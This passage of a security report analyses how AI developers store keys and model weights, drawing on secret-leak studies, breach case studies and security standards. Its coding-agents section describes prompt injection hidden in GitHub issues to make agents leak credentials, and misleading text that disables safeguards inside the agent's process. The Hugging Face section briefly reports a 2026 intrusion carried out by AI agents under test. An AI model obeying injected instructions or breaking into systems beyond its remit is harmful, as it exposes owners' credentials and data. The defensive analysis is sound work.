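| Configuration files that connect AI models to other software, on public GitHub | 24,008 | 2,117 | 8.8% |
| Private GitLab code servers left open to the internet | 57,000 | About 6,800 | 12% |
| Private Docker registries left open to the internet | 23,000 | About 3,500 | 15% |
| 6,943 machines infected by the Shai-Hulud 2 malware | 33,185 | At least 3,760 | 11% |

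These shares are minimums, because many secrets can't be tested automatically. For example, a scanner can't test a password if it can't identify the system the password belongs to. On the GitLab servers, 37,000 of the 57,000 secrets were of this general kind. If all the working secrets were among the other 20,000, about a third of those worked.

Owners are also slow to revoke keys. In January 2026, the company retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64 per cent still did. A key may be built into several programs, and a team that doesn't know which ones may leave the key active to avoid breaking them.

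AI developers keep their most valuable code in private repositories, so GitGuardian's figures for internal code may matter more to them. It found at least one secret in 32.2 per cent of internal repositories, compared with 5.6 per cent of public ones. The internal repositories presumably belong to its customers, who may not be typical. Of the incidents GitGuardian recorded, 28 per cent originated entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where employees paste keys while fixing urgent faults.

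### Wiz's study of AI companies

For its 2025 *Exposure Report*, the cloud-security company Wiz scanned the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI firms, excluding the few with no GitHub presence. Of the rest, 65 per cent, or about 30 companies, had leaked at least one verified secret.

The researchers searched more places than most scanners do, including each project's history, deleted forks, automated build logs and gists (short pieces of code that users share on GitHub). They also identified employees and contributors and scanned their personal repositories. One company had leaked a secret even though it had 14 members on GitHub and no public repositories of its own.

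The most serious example was an unnamed company's access token for Hugging Face, where many developers store models. Wiz found the token in a deleted fork, and it gave access to about 1,000 private models. The company's employees had also leaked keys to Weights & Biases, a service for tracking experiments. These keys exposed training data for many private models. Encryption at rest doesn't protect data from someone with a stolen token or login.

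Meli and colleagues found that repositories with leaked secrets were very rarely forks, so forks may account for few leaks overall. The Hugging Face token shows that a leak from a single fork can still be serious.

The 65 per cent figure is less informative than these examples because a company with one leaked key for a minor service counts the same as a company that exposed its models. Wiz doesn't explain in the post how it verified the secrets or say how many were serious, and it advertises its own product on the same page. Wiz reported the leaks to the companies, but almost half of the reports reached no one or got no reply.

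### Secret managers and the problem of the first secret

The software vault described earlier is one type of secret manager, a service that gives stored secrets to authorised programs on request. The large cloud providers offer their own. A team can replace a key in one place instead of searching for every copy, and can check the log to see which program fetched it. The secret manager can't control a secret after it has been fetched. The program holds it in memory, and an employee with access can still paste it into a chat. GitGuardian found that only 4 per cent of secrets appeared both in code and in tools such as Slack. It interprets this as a sign that some companies use a vault to keep keys out of their code but still share them in messages.

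A secret manager also creates the problem of the first secret, which is where to store the credential a program uses to log in to it. The manager needs this credential to identify the program requesting a secret. If the developer puts it in an environment variable, anyone who copies it can fetch all the secrets the program is allowed to have. If the developer encrypts it, the decryption key must also be stored somewhere.

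Workload identity solves most of it by relying on the platform that starts the program, such as a cloud provider or Kubernetes, a common system for running containers. The platform already knows which program it is starting, so the program doesn't need to bring a secret of its own. An April version of the IETF draft, Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho (2026), in *Workload Identity Practices*, describes how this works on several platforms. The details vary, but a typical exchange goes like this:

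1. The developer gives the KMS or secret manager a rule, for example that a job named "fine-tune" in the training cluster may unwrap the data key for one particular checkpoint.
2. The platform starts the job and gives it a token. The token states the job's name, the service it is for and when it expires, and carries the platform's digital signature.
3. The job sends the token to the service, or exchanges it for a short-lived credential that the service accepts.
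4. The service checks the signature with the platform's public key, checks the other details and applies the developer's rule.

The token names its intended service because a service that receives it could otherwise use it to impersonate the job elsewhere. The platform replaces the token before it expires, so the developer has no long-lived password to store or rotate.

The financial software company Intuit works this way. *Why Intuit is Thrilled About the Evolution of the Twelve-Factor Model* (Weaver, 2025) describes how the company's platform gives each program short-lived credentials tied to its role, and proposes adding workload identity to the twelve factors. GitGuardian also recommends moving from stored secrets to workload identity, and mentions SPIFFE, an open standard for it.

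Developers still have to trust the platform. Anyone who steals its signing key can create a token for any job, so that key belongs in an HSM. An employee who is allowed to start jobs under the name "fine-tune" can get that job's access without stealing anything. The token identifies a program only by the name the platform gives it, whereas attested key release also checks the hardware and software.

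### One training job, before and after

Suppose a developer stores 500 checkpoints of two terabytes each, and a fine-tuning job needs one of them. The job reads a storage key from an environment variable. The key is valid for a year and gives read access to every checkpoint, and the storage service decrypts the files for anyone who presents the key.

In the second version, the developer encrypts each checkpoint before uploading it. The platform gives the job a token that lasts an hour. The job exchanges this token for a temporary storage credential, downloads the encrypted checkpoint, and calls the KMS to unwrap that checkpoint's data key. The job then decrypts the file in its own memory.

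An intruder who gains control of the job would get the following:

| | Storage key in a variable | Workload identity and KMS |
|---|---|---|
| Credential to copy | A key that works until it expires or someone revokes it | A token that expires within an hour, though the intruder can get new ones while inside the job |
| Checkpoints within reach | All 500, or one petabyte | One, or two terabytes |
| Data key | None, because the storage service does the decryption | The key for that one checkpoint |
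| Weights in the job's memory | Readable | Readable |
| Access after the job ends | The storage key still works | The data key still decrypts any copy of the encrypted checkpoint |
| Log entries | Requests from a key that other jobs may share | Requests under this job's name |

The second version doesn't protect the checkpoint the job is using, because the intruder can take the weights or the data key from memory. The program can reduce the risk by erasing the data key right after decrypting the file, but it can't erase the weights until it finishes using them.

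The one-hour limit also might not prevent theft of the whole checkpoint. An intruder who copied the storage credential and left could download the entire file in 27 minutes over a ten-gigabit connection. Over a one-gigabit connection, they could download about 450 GB in an hour, less than a quarter of the file.

The main gain is that the other 499 checkpoints stay out of reach. Most of this comes from the narrower permission, which a developer could also get by creating a permanent key for each checkpoint. But someone would have to deliver 500 keys to the right jobs and replace them regularly, and each could leak in any of the ways described above. With workload identity, the platform handles delivery and replacement, which makes narrow permissions practical.

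### Coding agents and developers' credentials

AI coding agents, which use a language model to read files, write code and run commands, often run on a developer's own computer under the developer's account. There, they can read the same .env files, environment variables and saved cloud logins as the developer. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) calls these "ambient bearer secrets", because the agent, the programs it starts and other software on the machine can all read them, and they work from anywhere.

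Developer machines hold many such secrets. On those infected by Shai-Hulud 2, each working secret appeared in about eight places on average, including settings files and tool caches. Automated build servers, which agents also use, made up 59 per cent of the infected machines.

An agent with this access can leak a secret without trying to steal it. If it runs a command that prints a key, the output becomes part of the text the model processes, and the key may then reach the company that runs the model and the saved record of the conversation. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that existing scanners don't cover this route because they look for keys in code. They can also miss a key written into an agent's plain-language instructions.

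Attackers can try to cause a leak through prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a bug report. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly (2026) searched GitHub's issues, comments and proposed code changes for hidden text addressed to AI systems. Attacks were rare, at about one in 3.3 million items, which suggests around 40 in the whole collection. But they targeted the agents that project maintainers use to sort reports, review code and run builds, and a build agent often has credentials for publishing software. The study covered only hidden text on GitHub, so it doesn't measure how often agents meet such instructions on other websites or in visible text.

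Coding agents may also commit secrets. GitGuardian reports that 3.2 per cent of public GitHub commits naming Anthropic's Claude Code as a co-author in 2025 leaked a secret, against 1.5 per cent of all public commits. It also reports that the monthly rate for Claude Code commits peaked in August at 31 secrets per thousand and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for commits by humans alone. The yearly figure, equal to 32 per thousand, is higher than the August peak, which is impossible for an average of the monthly rates. GitGuardian may have calculated the two differently, so the decline is a safer conclusion than the exact ratio between Claude Code commits and all commits.

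Even a real difference would not prove that the agent caused the leaks. For much of the year, Claude Code commits were about twice as long as others, which gave them more opportunities for mistakes. They may also have come more often from beginners. GitGuardian links the improvement to a new Claude model released in September or to changes in how people worked with it, but can't tell from its data which explanation is right.

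Connections between agents and other software are another weak point. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving models access to tools and data. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53 per cent relied on permanent keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5 per cent used OAuth, a standard that can issue limited, short-lived tokens. GitGuardian reports that some official setup guides show users how to put a key directly in the configuration file.

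The evidence on keys that AI agents publish themselves is weaker. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of the AI-agent social network Moltbook, found 572 strings that resembled API keys in posts and comments by 101 agents. These are pattern matches, so some could be example keys or made up.

*Agent Authenticator* warns that text that misleads an agent's model can also switch off safeguards running in the agent's own process. A safer design keeps the key outside that process. The agent asks a separate program to make a request, and that program checks the request, adds the key and returns only the result. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* tests such a design, in which a vault supplies the key. An agent can still misuse an approved request, so the separate program needs narrow rules.

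The agent should also have its own workload identity instead of borrowing the developer's login. An administrator can then tell from the logs whether a person or an agent made a request, and can withdraw the agent's access without locking out the developer. For a company that trains models, a sensible first rule would be to let an agent unwrap a checkpoint's data key only when its task requires that checkpoint.

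## What breach reports show about stolen and misused keys

Scans find keys left in public places, but they rarely show whether anyone used them. Breach reports describe successful attacks, so they can show where a key was, how the intruder reached it and whether an HSM would have helped. They come from victims, official reviewers and courts. Victims know their own systems best, but they want to reassure customers and sometimes publish an explanation before they have evidence for it, as Microsoft did after the best-documented key theft of recent years.

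### The stolen Microsoft signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The main account is by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) links the group to the Chinese government. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

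When someone logs in to their email, Microsoft's identity service issues a token, a short statement of who the person is, and signs it. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox. The group Storm-0558 had a copy of one private signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, which was enough to create and sign tokens on its own computers without knowing anyone's password.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but left it active. It replaced keys of this type by hand, and it stopped doing so that year after the manual process contributed to a large outage. It also had no alert for old keys. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but the mail servers accepted it for government and business accounts too, because Microsoft's software libraries didn't check which kind of account a key covered and the mail system's developers assumed that they did.

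Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) originally reported that a signing program crashed in April 2021 and that a fault left the key in the crash dump, a copy of the program's memory. In that explanation, staff moved the file to a debugging system on the office network, and the group then took over the account of an engineer who could open it.

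In March 2024, Microsoft added a correction saying that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It still thought staff had most likely let the key leave the protected signing system by mistake. The Cyber Safety Review Board criticised Microsoft for taking six months to correct the original version, though the company had realised soon after publication that parts of it were wrong. Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a secret quantum computer, but no longer had the logs that could have settled the question.

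Storm-0558 had been inside Microsoft's network in 2021. Microsoft had bought a small company, Affirmed Networks, and given a corporate login to one of its engineers, whose computer the group had already compromised. Microsoft believes this intrusion is connected to the one in 2023 but has no direct evidence.

Whether an HSM would have prevented the theft depends on how the key was stolen, which is unknown. An HSM would have prevented theft from a crash dump, because the key would never have been in the signing program's memory. It would also have prevented copying the key from a file. An intruder who controlled the signing program could still have misused the key through the HSM, and might have collected tokens dated for future use.

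Retiring the key on time would have been a more reliable safeguard. If the group stole the key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, the key would have been unusable two years later, however the group had obtained it.

### Moving the signing keys into hardware

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended keeping signing keys in isolated systems, with HSMs where feasible, but accepted that traditional HSMs may not suit every scale. If a billion accounts each need a new token every hour, the service has to sign roughly 278,000 tokens per second. If one large HSM can make 10,000 RSA signatures per second, the service needs 28 of them, plus spares for busy periods and breakdowns. A company of Microsoft's size can afford that, but every login then depends on the HSMs being available.

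A cheaper design works like envelope encryption. The HSM holds a long-term key and uses it only to certify short-lived signing keys, which the servers keep in memory for a day. A thief could still copy a short-lived key, but it would soon expire.

By September 2024, Microsoft was using its own managed HSM service to generate, store and automatically replace its token-signing keys, according to its *Securing our future* (2024). *Securing our future* (2025) adds that Microsoft had moved the signing service for consumer accounts into confidential virtual machines and was moving the one for business accounts. According to Microsoft's summary of its November 2025 progress report, about 95 per cent of the machines in the business-account service had moved by then.

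The confidential machines matter because an HSM doesn't protect the program that sends it requests. The 2025 update also mentions an isolated area of Windows alongside the HSMs, which may mean that some signing happens outside the HSMs for speed. Microsoft says each change helps against the methods it suspects Storm-0558 used. The claim is reasonable, but nobody can test it against the real attack while the attackers' route is unknown, and the progress figures are Microsoft's own.

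Other cloud providers had made different changes years earlier, after Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign that targeted Google and more than two dozen other companies. Google now records as many of its tokens as possible in a database when it issues them, so a forged token fails even if its signature is valid. Amazon gives each customer separate keys and ties each signature to one specific request. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends both approaches, along with replacing keys automatically, for example every month. It also wants providers to keep access logs while a key is in use and for at least two years afterwards.

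An AI developer could apply most of this advice to its wrapping keys. If each model had its own wrapping key, a thief who extracted one key could decrypt only that model's checkpoints. The advice on logs may be even more useful, because a developer that can't tell when a wrapping key leaked has to assume that every file protected by that key is exposed.

The history of Storm-0558 also suggests that some state-backed groups deliberately look for keys. Investigators link the group to Operation Aurora, a campaign in which it tried to find out where organisations kept the keys for their login cookies. They also link it to a 2011 theft from the security company RSA, in which intruders took the secret values behind login devices used by tens of millions of people.

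### Encryption keys in memory at CircleCI

In December 2022, an intruder stole many secrets that customers had stored with the build service CircleCI. The data were encrypted, but CircleCI (2023) reported that the intruder also extracted encryption keys from a running process.

The attack began on 16 December with malware on an engineer's laptop, which the company's antivirus software missed. The engineer had logged in with two-factor authentication, and the malware stole the resulting session cookie, a small file that keeps a user logged in. The cookie let the intruder impersonate the engineer from another computer without repeating the two-factor check. The engineer's job included creating access tokens for production systems, so the intruder could create them too. The intruder explored these systems on 19 December and copied the data on 22 December.

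CircleCI doesn't specify which keys the intruder extracted. An HSM would have protected a wrapping key, but not data keys that the program was already using to decrypt records.

An HSM would probably have slowed the theft and logged which data keys the intruder obtained. But in three days, an automated program making one request per second could unwrap about 259,000 keys. A rate limit low enough to prevent this might also have stopped CircleCI from running its customers' jobs.

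This case is the closest to an attack on an AI developer's inference servers, because engineers also need access to those servers to fix them. The most useful protections therefore limit what an engineer's session can do, such as requiring a fresh login before any production access, or tying the session to the laptop's TPM so that a copied cookie doesn't work on another machine.

A customer noticed suspicious activity on 29 December 2022, and on 4 January 2023 CircleCI warned everyone and told customers to replace every secret they had stored with it. CircleCI took a week to replace customers' GitHub tokens itself, even after GitHub raised its limit on requests. Customers' own repairs could take longer. The British Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) lists a repair time of 673 hours, or about four weeks.

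CircleCI knew of fewer than five customers who had found intruders in their other systems, but it couldn't check the rest because the stolen secrets worked on services it didn't run. It restricted production access to a small group of employees and required additional authentication. It also planned to replace customers' tokens automatically and make employees' permissions expire sooner. Its first recommendation to customers was to use short-lived identity tokens wherever possible, so that CircleCI would hold fewer permanent secrets that could be stolen. CircleCI didn't mention HSMs in its plans.

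### False certificates from DigiNotar's HSM

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that confirms which public key belongs to which website. Web browsers trusted its signatures, so anyone who obtained them could impersonate any site. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a network HSM, in a physically secure room and on a separate part of its network. In July 2011, an intruder used those keys to issue hundreds of false certificates, apparently without copying any of the keys.

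The Dutch security company Fox-IT investigated the breach. Its report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), describes how the intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June and from there into its office network. DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments, but its firewall allowed many exceptions. By 1 July, the intruder had reached the segment with the certificate servers and could control their screens remotely. The intruder's attempts to create certificates failed until 10 July, when one succeeded.

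The HSM would sign with a key only after someone had activated the key with a smartcard. This could have stopped the attack, because the intruder was probably in another country and had no card. But some servers automatically issued signed lists of cancelled certificates, so their keys must have been active at those times. DigiNotar had no records of when staff had used the cards, except that the card for a certificate service used in shop payments had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout. If so, the intruder couldn't have used that service's keys.

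Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false DigiNotar certificates but could not rule out others. The intruder had full control of all eight certificate servers, which stored their own logs, and had deleted or changed some records. Some false certificates could also have been near-perfect copies of genuine ones. DigiNotar therefore couldn't separate good certificates from bad, and the rules required it to revoke everything those servers had issued, as they would have if a key had been stolen.

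One false certificate, for Google's websites, helped someone intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. The attack continued until late August, when an internet user published the certificate. DigiNotar had detected the intrusion on 19 July and by the end of the month thought it was contained. *Operation Black Tulip*, from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticised the company for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt.

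DigiNotar already had an HSM, so a more secure HSM would not have helped. Keeping the smartcards in a vault between signings would have helped, though it would have been less convenient, as would keeping a log on a separate machine that the intruder couldn't reach. After the breach, Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can search for certificates issued in their name. Chrome has required new certificates to appear in such logs since 2018.

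An AI developer can make a similar comparison between two independent records. Suppose its scheduling system started 1,000 inference servers last night, and the KMS unwrapped the model's data key 1,003 times. Someone needs to explain the three extra requests. An intruder would have to alter both records to hide them, which is much harder if different teams run the two systems.

### Microsoft's 38-terabyte storage link

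Attackers sometimes don't need a key. In June 2023, researchers at Wiz found a link in a public GitHub repository belonging to Microsoft's AI researchers. The link was meant for downloading open-source image-recognition models, but it gave access to the whole storage account, which held 38 terabytes of data. The data included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

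The link included a shared access signature, a token that grants access to Azure storage. Anyone who knows the storage account's secret key can create one. The token specifies which files it covers, what its holder may do and when it expires, and it includes a code computed from these terms with the key. The storage service recomputes the code to check that nobody has changed the terms.

The researcher who created this token gave it access to the entire account, including permission to change and delete files, and eventually set it to expire in 2051. The write permission was as serious as the read permission because the models were in a format that can run code when a program loads them. An attacker could have replaced them with versions that took over the computers of people who downloaded them.

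Encryption at rest gave no protection against someone with a valid token, even if an HSM held the wrapping key. Storing the account key in an HSM would not have helped either, unless the HSM also blocked the signing of tokens with such broad terms. The service doesn't keep a list of these tokens, so administrators can't look them up. They can cancel one only by replacing the account key, which also cancels every other token made with it.

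Microsoft cancelled the token two days after Wiz reported it and said that no customer data had been exposed. Microsoft's scanner had detected the link earlier, but someone had marked the warning as a false alarm. The company then extended its scanning to look for storage tokens with excessive permissions or lifetimes. Azure also has a safer type of token, which depends on a user's login and lasts at most seven days. It would have reduced the exposure from almost three years to a week, although someone would have had to keep renewing the link for it to stay usable.

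### Secrets from Hugging Face Spaces

Hugging Face lets users run small applications, called Spaces, on its servers. Many Spaces need a secret key or token, for example to call a commercial model or download a private one. In May 2024, the company announced that someone had gained unauthorised access to the Spaces platform and might have read some of these secrets. It cancelled the Hugging Face tokens it found among them and advised users to replace any other keys they had stored.

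Hugging Face has not published a detailed account of how the intruder got in or how many secrets they read, so it is hard to judge what would have stopped them. The company said it was introducing a KMS for the secrets in Spaces. It also encouraged users to switch to tokens limited to particular models or datasets. It removed tokens that belonged to a whole organisation, which had been difficult to trace to individual users.

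A KMS would help if the intruder had copied a database of secrets, because they would get only encrypted values. It would help much less if they had taken over the system that starts the applications, since that system must decrypt the secrets to deliver them. Narrower tokens would help in both cases.

Hugging Face suffered another intrusion in July 2026, carried out by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. After any break-in like this, the safest course is to replace every credential the affected machines could read.

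### The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

In each of the two best-known leaks of model weights, the developer had given the weights to outsiders, and one of them passed the files on. No one has shown that either leak involved stolen keys or tokens.

Meta announced its LLaMA language models in February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The four models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, took up about 235 GB in total, so someone with a one-gigabit connection could copy them all in just over half an hour. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but users had already spread them widely. That July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that let almost anyone download it.

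The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Mistral's head, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an old Mistral model. The copy was quantised (compressed by storing its weights less precisely) and watermarked. A watermark can help a developer trace a leak, but Mensch didn't say whether this one had.

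An HSM at Meta or Mistral would not have prevented either leak, because the recipients needed plaintext weights and were allowed to have them. Attested key release might have prevented the Miqu leak. If the customer's servers had decrypted the model only inside a protected environment, its employees could have used the model without being able to copy it. This would not have worked for many of Meta's researchers, who wanted to examine and change the weights. Meta could have offered them accounts on its own machines, but that costs more and limits what they can study.

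### Linwei Ding's copies of Google files

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI infrastructure while secretly working with technology companies in China. US prosecutors said he took more than 1,000 files over about a year, starting in May 2022. The files described Google's AI chips, the servers that use them and the software that links thousands of chips into one system. The charges did not concern model weights.

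Prosecutors said he pasted text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This hid the copying from Google's monitoring. He also had a colleague scan his entry badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was working in the United States while he was in China.

In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. The court records are unusually reliable on what he did because his lawyers could challenge the evidence, but they are less useful on what Google changed afterwards, which was not at issue in the trial.

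Ding's job gave him permission to read the files, so any encryption system would have decrypted them for him. Copying model weights the same way would be much harder because of their size. An insider who wanted a model would more likely copy the 32-byte data key, if their job let them request it, and then look for a less closely watched copy of the encrypted file. Developers can make this harder by letting only programs request data keys and requiring two people to approve any exception.

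### Detected and undisclosed thefts

Only breaches that someone has both detected and disclosed can appear in this evidence. Outsiders played a large part in detecting the ones above.

| Case | First known intrusion or exposure | Noticed | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | 17 June 2011 | 19 July 2011 | DigiNotar, but an internet user exposed the false Google certificate |
| Microsoft storage link | July 2020 | June 2023 | Researchers at Wiz |
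| CircleCI | 16 December 2022 | 29 December 2022 | A customer |
| Storm-0558 | 15 May 2023, though the group probably took the key earlier | 15 June 2023 | The US State Department, a customer |
| LLaMA and Miqu | Unknown | March 2023 and January 2024 | Anyone who saw the public posts |

The State Department detected Storm-0558 partly because it paid for a more expensive licence that included extra logs. It had also written its own rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to warn of unusual access to mailboxes. Most other victims had no such logs. If the State Department had not detected the group, it might have kept reading email for much longer.

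In several of these cases, the attackers exposed the breach by using what they had stolen. Forged tokens left entries in a customer's log, the false certificate reached people's browsers, and whoever had the LLaMA weights posted them in public. A spy who stole a model and ran it privately would leave no such traces. The developer's best chance of detecting the theft would be to notice the copying itself, so breach reports probably underrepresent thefts of weights even compared with other breaches.

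Victims may also keep a breach secret. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI had told its staff but not the public, because the hacker had not taken information about customers or partners. The hacker reportedly did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Breach-reporting laws mostly cover personal data, so a company that lost only technical secrets might have no general duty to disclose the breach.

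As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of the weights of a closed frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time that the developer had not shared with outsiders). Some developers have accused competitors of distillation, or training a new model on the answers of an existing one, but that requires only a customer account and doesn't yield the original weights. The lack of a confirmed theft is mildly reassuring about criminals, who would probably try to sell or publish a stolen model, but it is very weak evidence about intelligence agencies, which would have every reason to keep one secret.

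### Sorting the breaches by what an HSM could prevent

The table groups the eight cases by how the attacker got access. CircleCI counts as extraction because the intruder took copies of keys, although the attack began with a stolen login.

An HSM would probably have prevented at most one or two of these losses, but HSMs may prevent a larger share of thefts overall. If an HSM stops an intruder from copying a key, there may be no loss to report, so its successes rarely become public. The cases are therefore better evidence of how attackers get around an HSM than of how often it works.

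| Kind of access | Case | What an HSM would have changed | What might have helped more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key extraction | Storm-0558 | Probably prevented the theft, if the key came from a crash dump or a copied file | Retiring the key on time; checking tokens against a record of those issued |
| Key extraction | CircleCI | Protected a wrapping key, but not data keys in memory | Tying logins to one device; fewer permanent secrets |
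| Key misuse | DigiNotar | Nothing, because the keys were already in one | Smartcards kept in a vault; logs on a separate machine |
| Exposed token | Microsoft storage link | Nothing, unless it refused to sign such a broad token | Read-only tokens for a few files, with short lifetimes |
| Exposed secrets | Hugging Face Spaces | Protected a copied database of secrets, but not secrets on their way to applications | Tokens limited to one model or dataset |
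| Authorised access | LLaMA | Nothing | Research accounts on Meta's own machines |
| Authorised access | Miqu | Nothing by itself | Attested key release on the customer's servers |
| Authorised access | Linwei Ding | Nothing | Narrower permission to read files; closer monitoring of uploads |

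## What standards require and AI developers disclose

Better key storage would have prevented at most one or two of those eight losses, so a developer has to decide how to divide its effort between key storage and other protections. Government agencies and researchers have published advice on this, and some developers have described what they do. The advice rests mainly on experts' judgement, and outsiders can rarely check the developers' descriptions.

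Few of these documents are legally binding. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to give each model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection, but it doesn't specify how to store encryption keys. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, or by other means.

### The NSA-led guidance on keys

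The plainest official advice on keys is in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which NSA wrote with CISA, the FBI and cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends that organisations encrypt sensitive AI information at rest, including model weights, outputs and logs, and "store encryption keys in a hardware security module (HSM) for later on-demand decryption".

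The agencies call these best practices and expect readers to adapt them. NSA (2024) said the guidance, released on 15 April 2024, was for owners of national security systems and for defence contractors that run AI systems built by someone else. It said the guidance could also help anyone who runs AI in a high-threat, high-value environment. A company that trains its own models is therefore not the main audience, though its inference servers need much the same protection.

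Other recommendations in the guidance also affect keys:

- Keep an encrypted copy of each model release in a tamper-proof archive, and store the keys in a vault or HSM so that nobody can reach both in the same place.
- Give only a few privileged users access to the weights, and require two of them to act together.
- Permanently delete keys and temporary models at the end of any process that exposed them.

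A developer may keep its encrypted backups with a cloud provider and the wrapping key in the same provider's KMS. The key is then separate from the backups only if different logins control them. If one administrator's account can both read the backups and use the key, an intruder who steals that login can decrypt the backups without extracting the key.

The agencies leave the hardest decisions about the HSM to the reader: which programs may request decryption, how many requests to allow, and which certification level the device needs. DigiNotar would have met the basic recommendation because it kept its keys in an HSM.

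The agencies propose isolating weights in a storage vault, in a separate restricted part of the network, or "using an HSM". The last option is confusing because an HSM that accepts a few kilobytes at a time can't usefully hold two terabytes of weights. Developers should probably read this as advice to keep the wrapping key in the HSM.

### RAND's priorities and its SL3 controls

In May 2024, a month after the NSA guidance, RAND put different measures first. It advised leading AI developers to:

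- keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems;
- authorise fewer people to use them;
- harden the interfaces through which someone could copy weights;
- hire outsiders to test the defences by attacking them;
- use several layers of protection, in case one fails;
- set up a programme to detect and deter dishonest insiders;
- adopt confidential computing.

RAND's list covers measures that were not yet in wide use but that developers could adopt within a year. It omits HSMs and ordinary encryption of stored files, the latter probably because cloud storage services already encrypted files by default. The list does include confidential computing, which also depends on good key custody.

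The measures get much more demanding from one RAND level to the next. SL1 consists of standard security products. The measures for the most capable attackers include advanced network isolation, and RAND said some of them were not yet feasible. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote the underlying report, and one of them was from the security company Pattern Labs and had a commercial interest in stricter security. But some of the main recommendations, such as removing access that people don't need, require no purchase.

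RAND's 2026 guide to AI security lists 19 controls for model weights. Several call for encryption, and one calls for hardware-based encryption of stored weights, but none of the 19 specifies where to keep the keys. A self-encrypting disk would arguably satisfy the hardware control, though it wouldn't stop an intruder with a stolen login.

General security standards allow a similar choice. For unreleased weights, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or an approximate equivalent, such as the high-impact baseline in NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. The catalogue's control for storing cryptographic keys, SC-28(3), lets an organisation choose between a "hardware-protected key store" and safeguards that it defines itself. A developer could therefore apply the control with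 either an HSM or a software vault.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, turns SL3 into a much more detailed checklist. It adapts 262 controls from SP 800-53 to protect weights against organised criminals and insiders, and covers 31 kinds of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND proposes the controls for voluntary use and expects that a developer could introduce them in six to 12 months, an average of about five to ten a week.

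The common numbering helps a company that already follows NIST's catalogue see which controls it is missing. But the number of completed controls is a poor measure of progress, because some matter far more than others. A developer could implement 250 of them and still let every engineer use their login to unwrap the data key for its best model.

### What the SL5 draft requires

In their SL5 draft of March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues choose the hardware-protected key store from the two options in NIST's control and place it inside the AI accelerator. A dedicated part of the chip holds the keys for decrypting data and proving the chip's identity, and the server has no access to it.

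Under the SL5 draft, the weights stay encrypted until they are inside the accelerator, so the server passes on data it can't read. This protects the data key in a way NSA's advice doesn't, because a separate HSM sends that key to the server in plaintext. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that today's accelerators don't meet all of their requirements and that chip makers need years to add such features.

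They also call for two people to approve sensitive operations, especially those involving the most capable models "or cryptographic keys protecting them". For operations on weights, at least one must be a custodian with the highest of the draft's five personnel clearances. The system can enforce this by splitting a secret between the two people or by refusing to act until both have approved. NIST suggests rotating the pairs to reduce the chance of collusion.

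The most disruptive requirement is the weight enclave, an isolated network for every system that needs direct access to the weights, including those for training, inference and fine-tuning. Only tested and digitally signed code can run there, so researchers can't experiment freely in a notebook and need approval for even a small experiment on the weights. Each enclave must fit in one building, have no direct network link to other enclaves and send data out only slowly. Larger transfers must go on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that these limits might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

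The document is version 0.1 of a voluntary standard and covers only measures that take years to prepare. It is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It lists senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI as contributors, with a note that being listed doesn't imply endorsement of everything in the draft. Their participation doesn't commit either company to the standard.

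Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether FIPS 140-3 level 3 is enough to protect traffic between sites against the strongest states. They say equipment that NSA certifies for classified traffic may be preferable, but a private company needs the government's cooperation to get it. They are also unsure whether a company can credibly certify its own buildings, which the draft currently allows.

### Keys first or copies first

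NSA and RAND both recommend more than one kind of protection. NSA also recommends isolated storage and hardened interfaces, and RAND's list includes confidential computing. They differ on which measures to put first, which matters to a developer that can't adopt them all at once.

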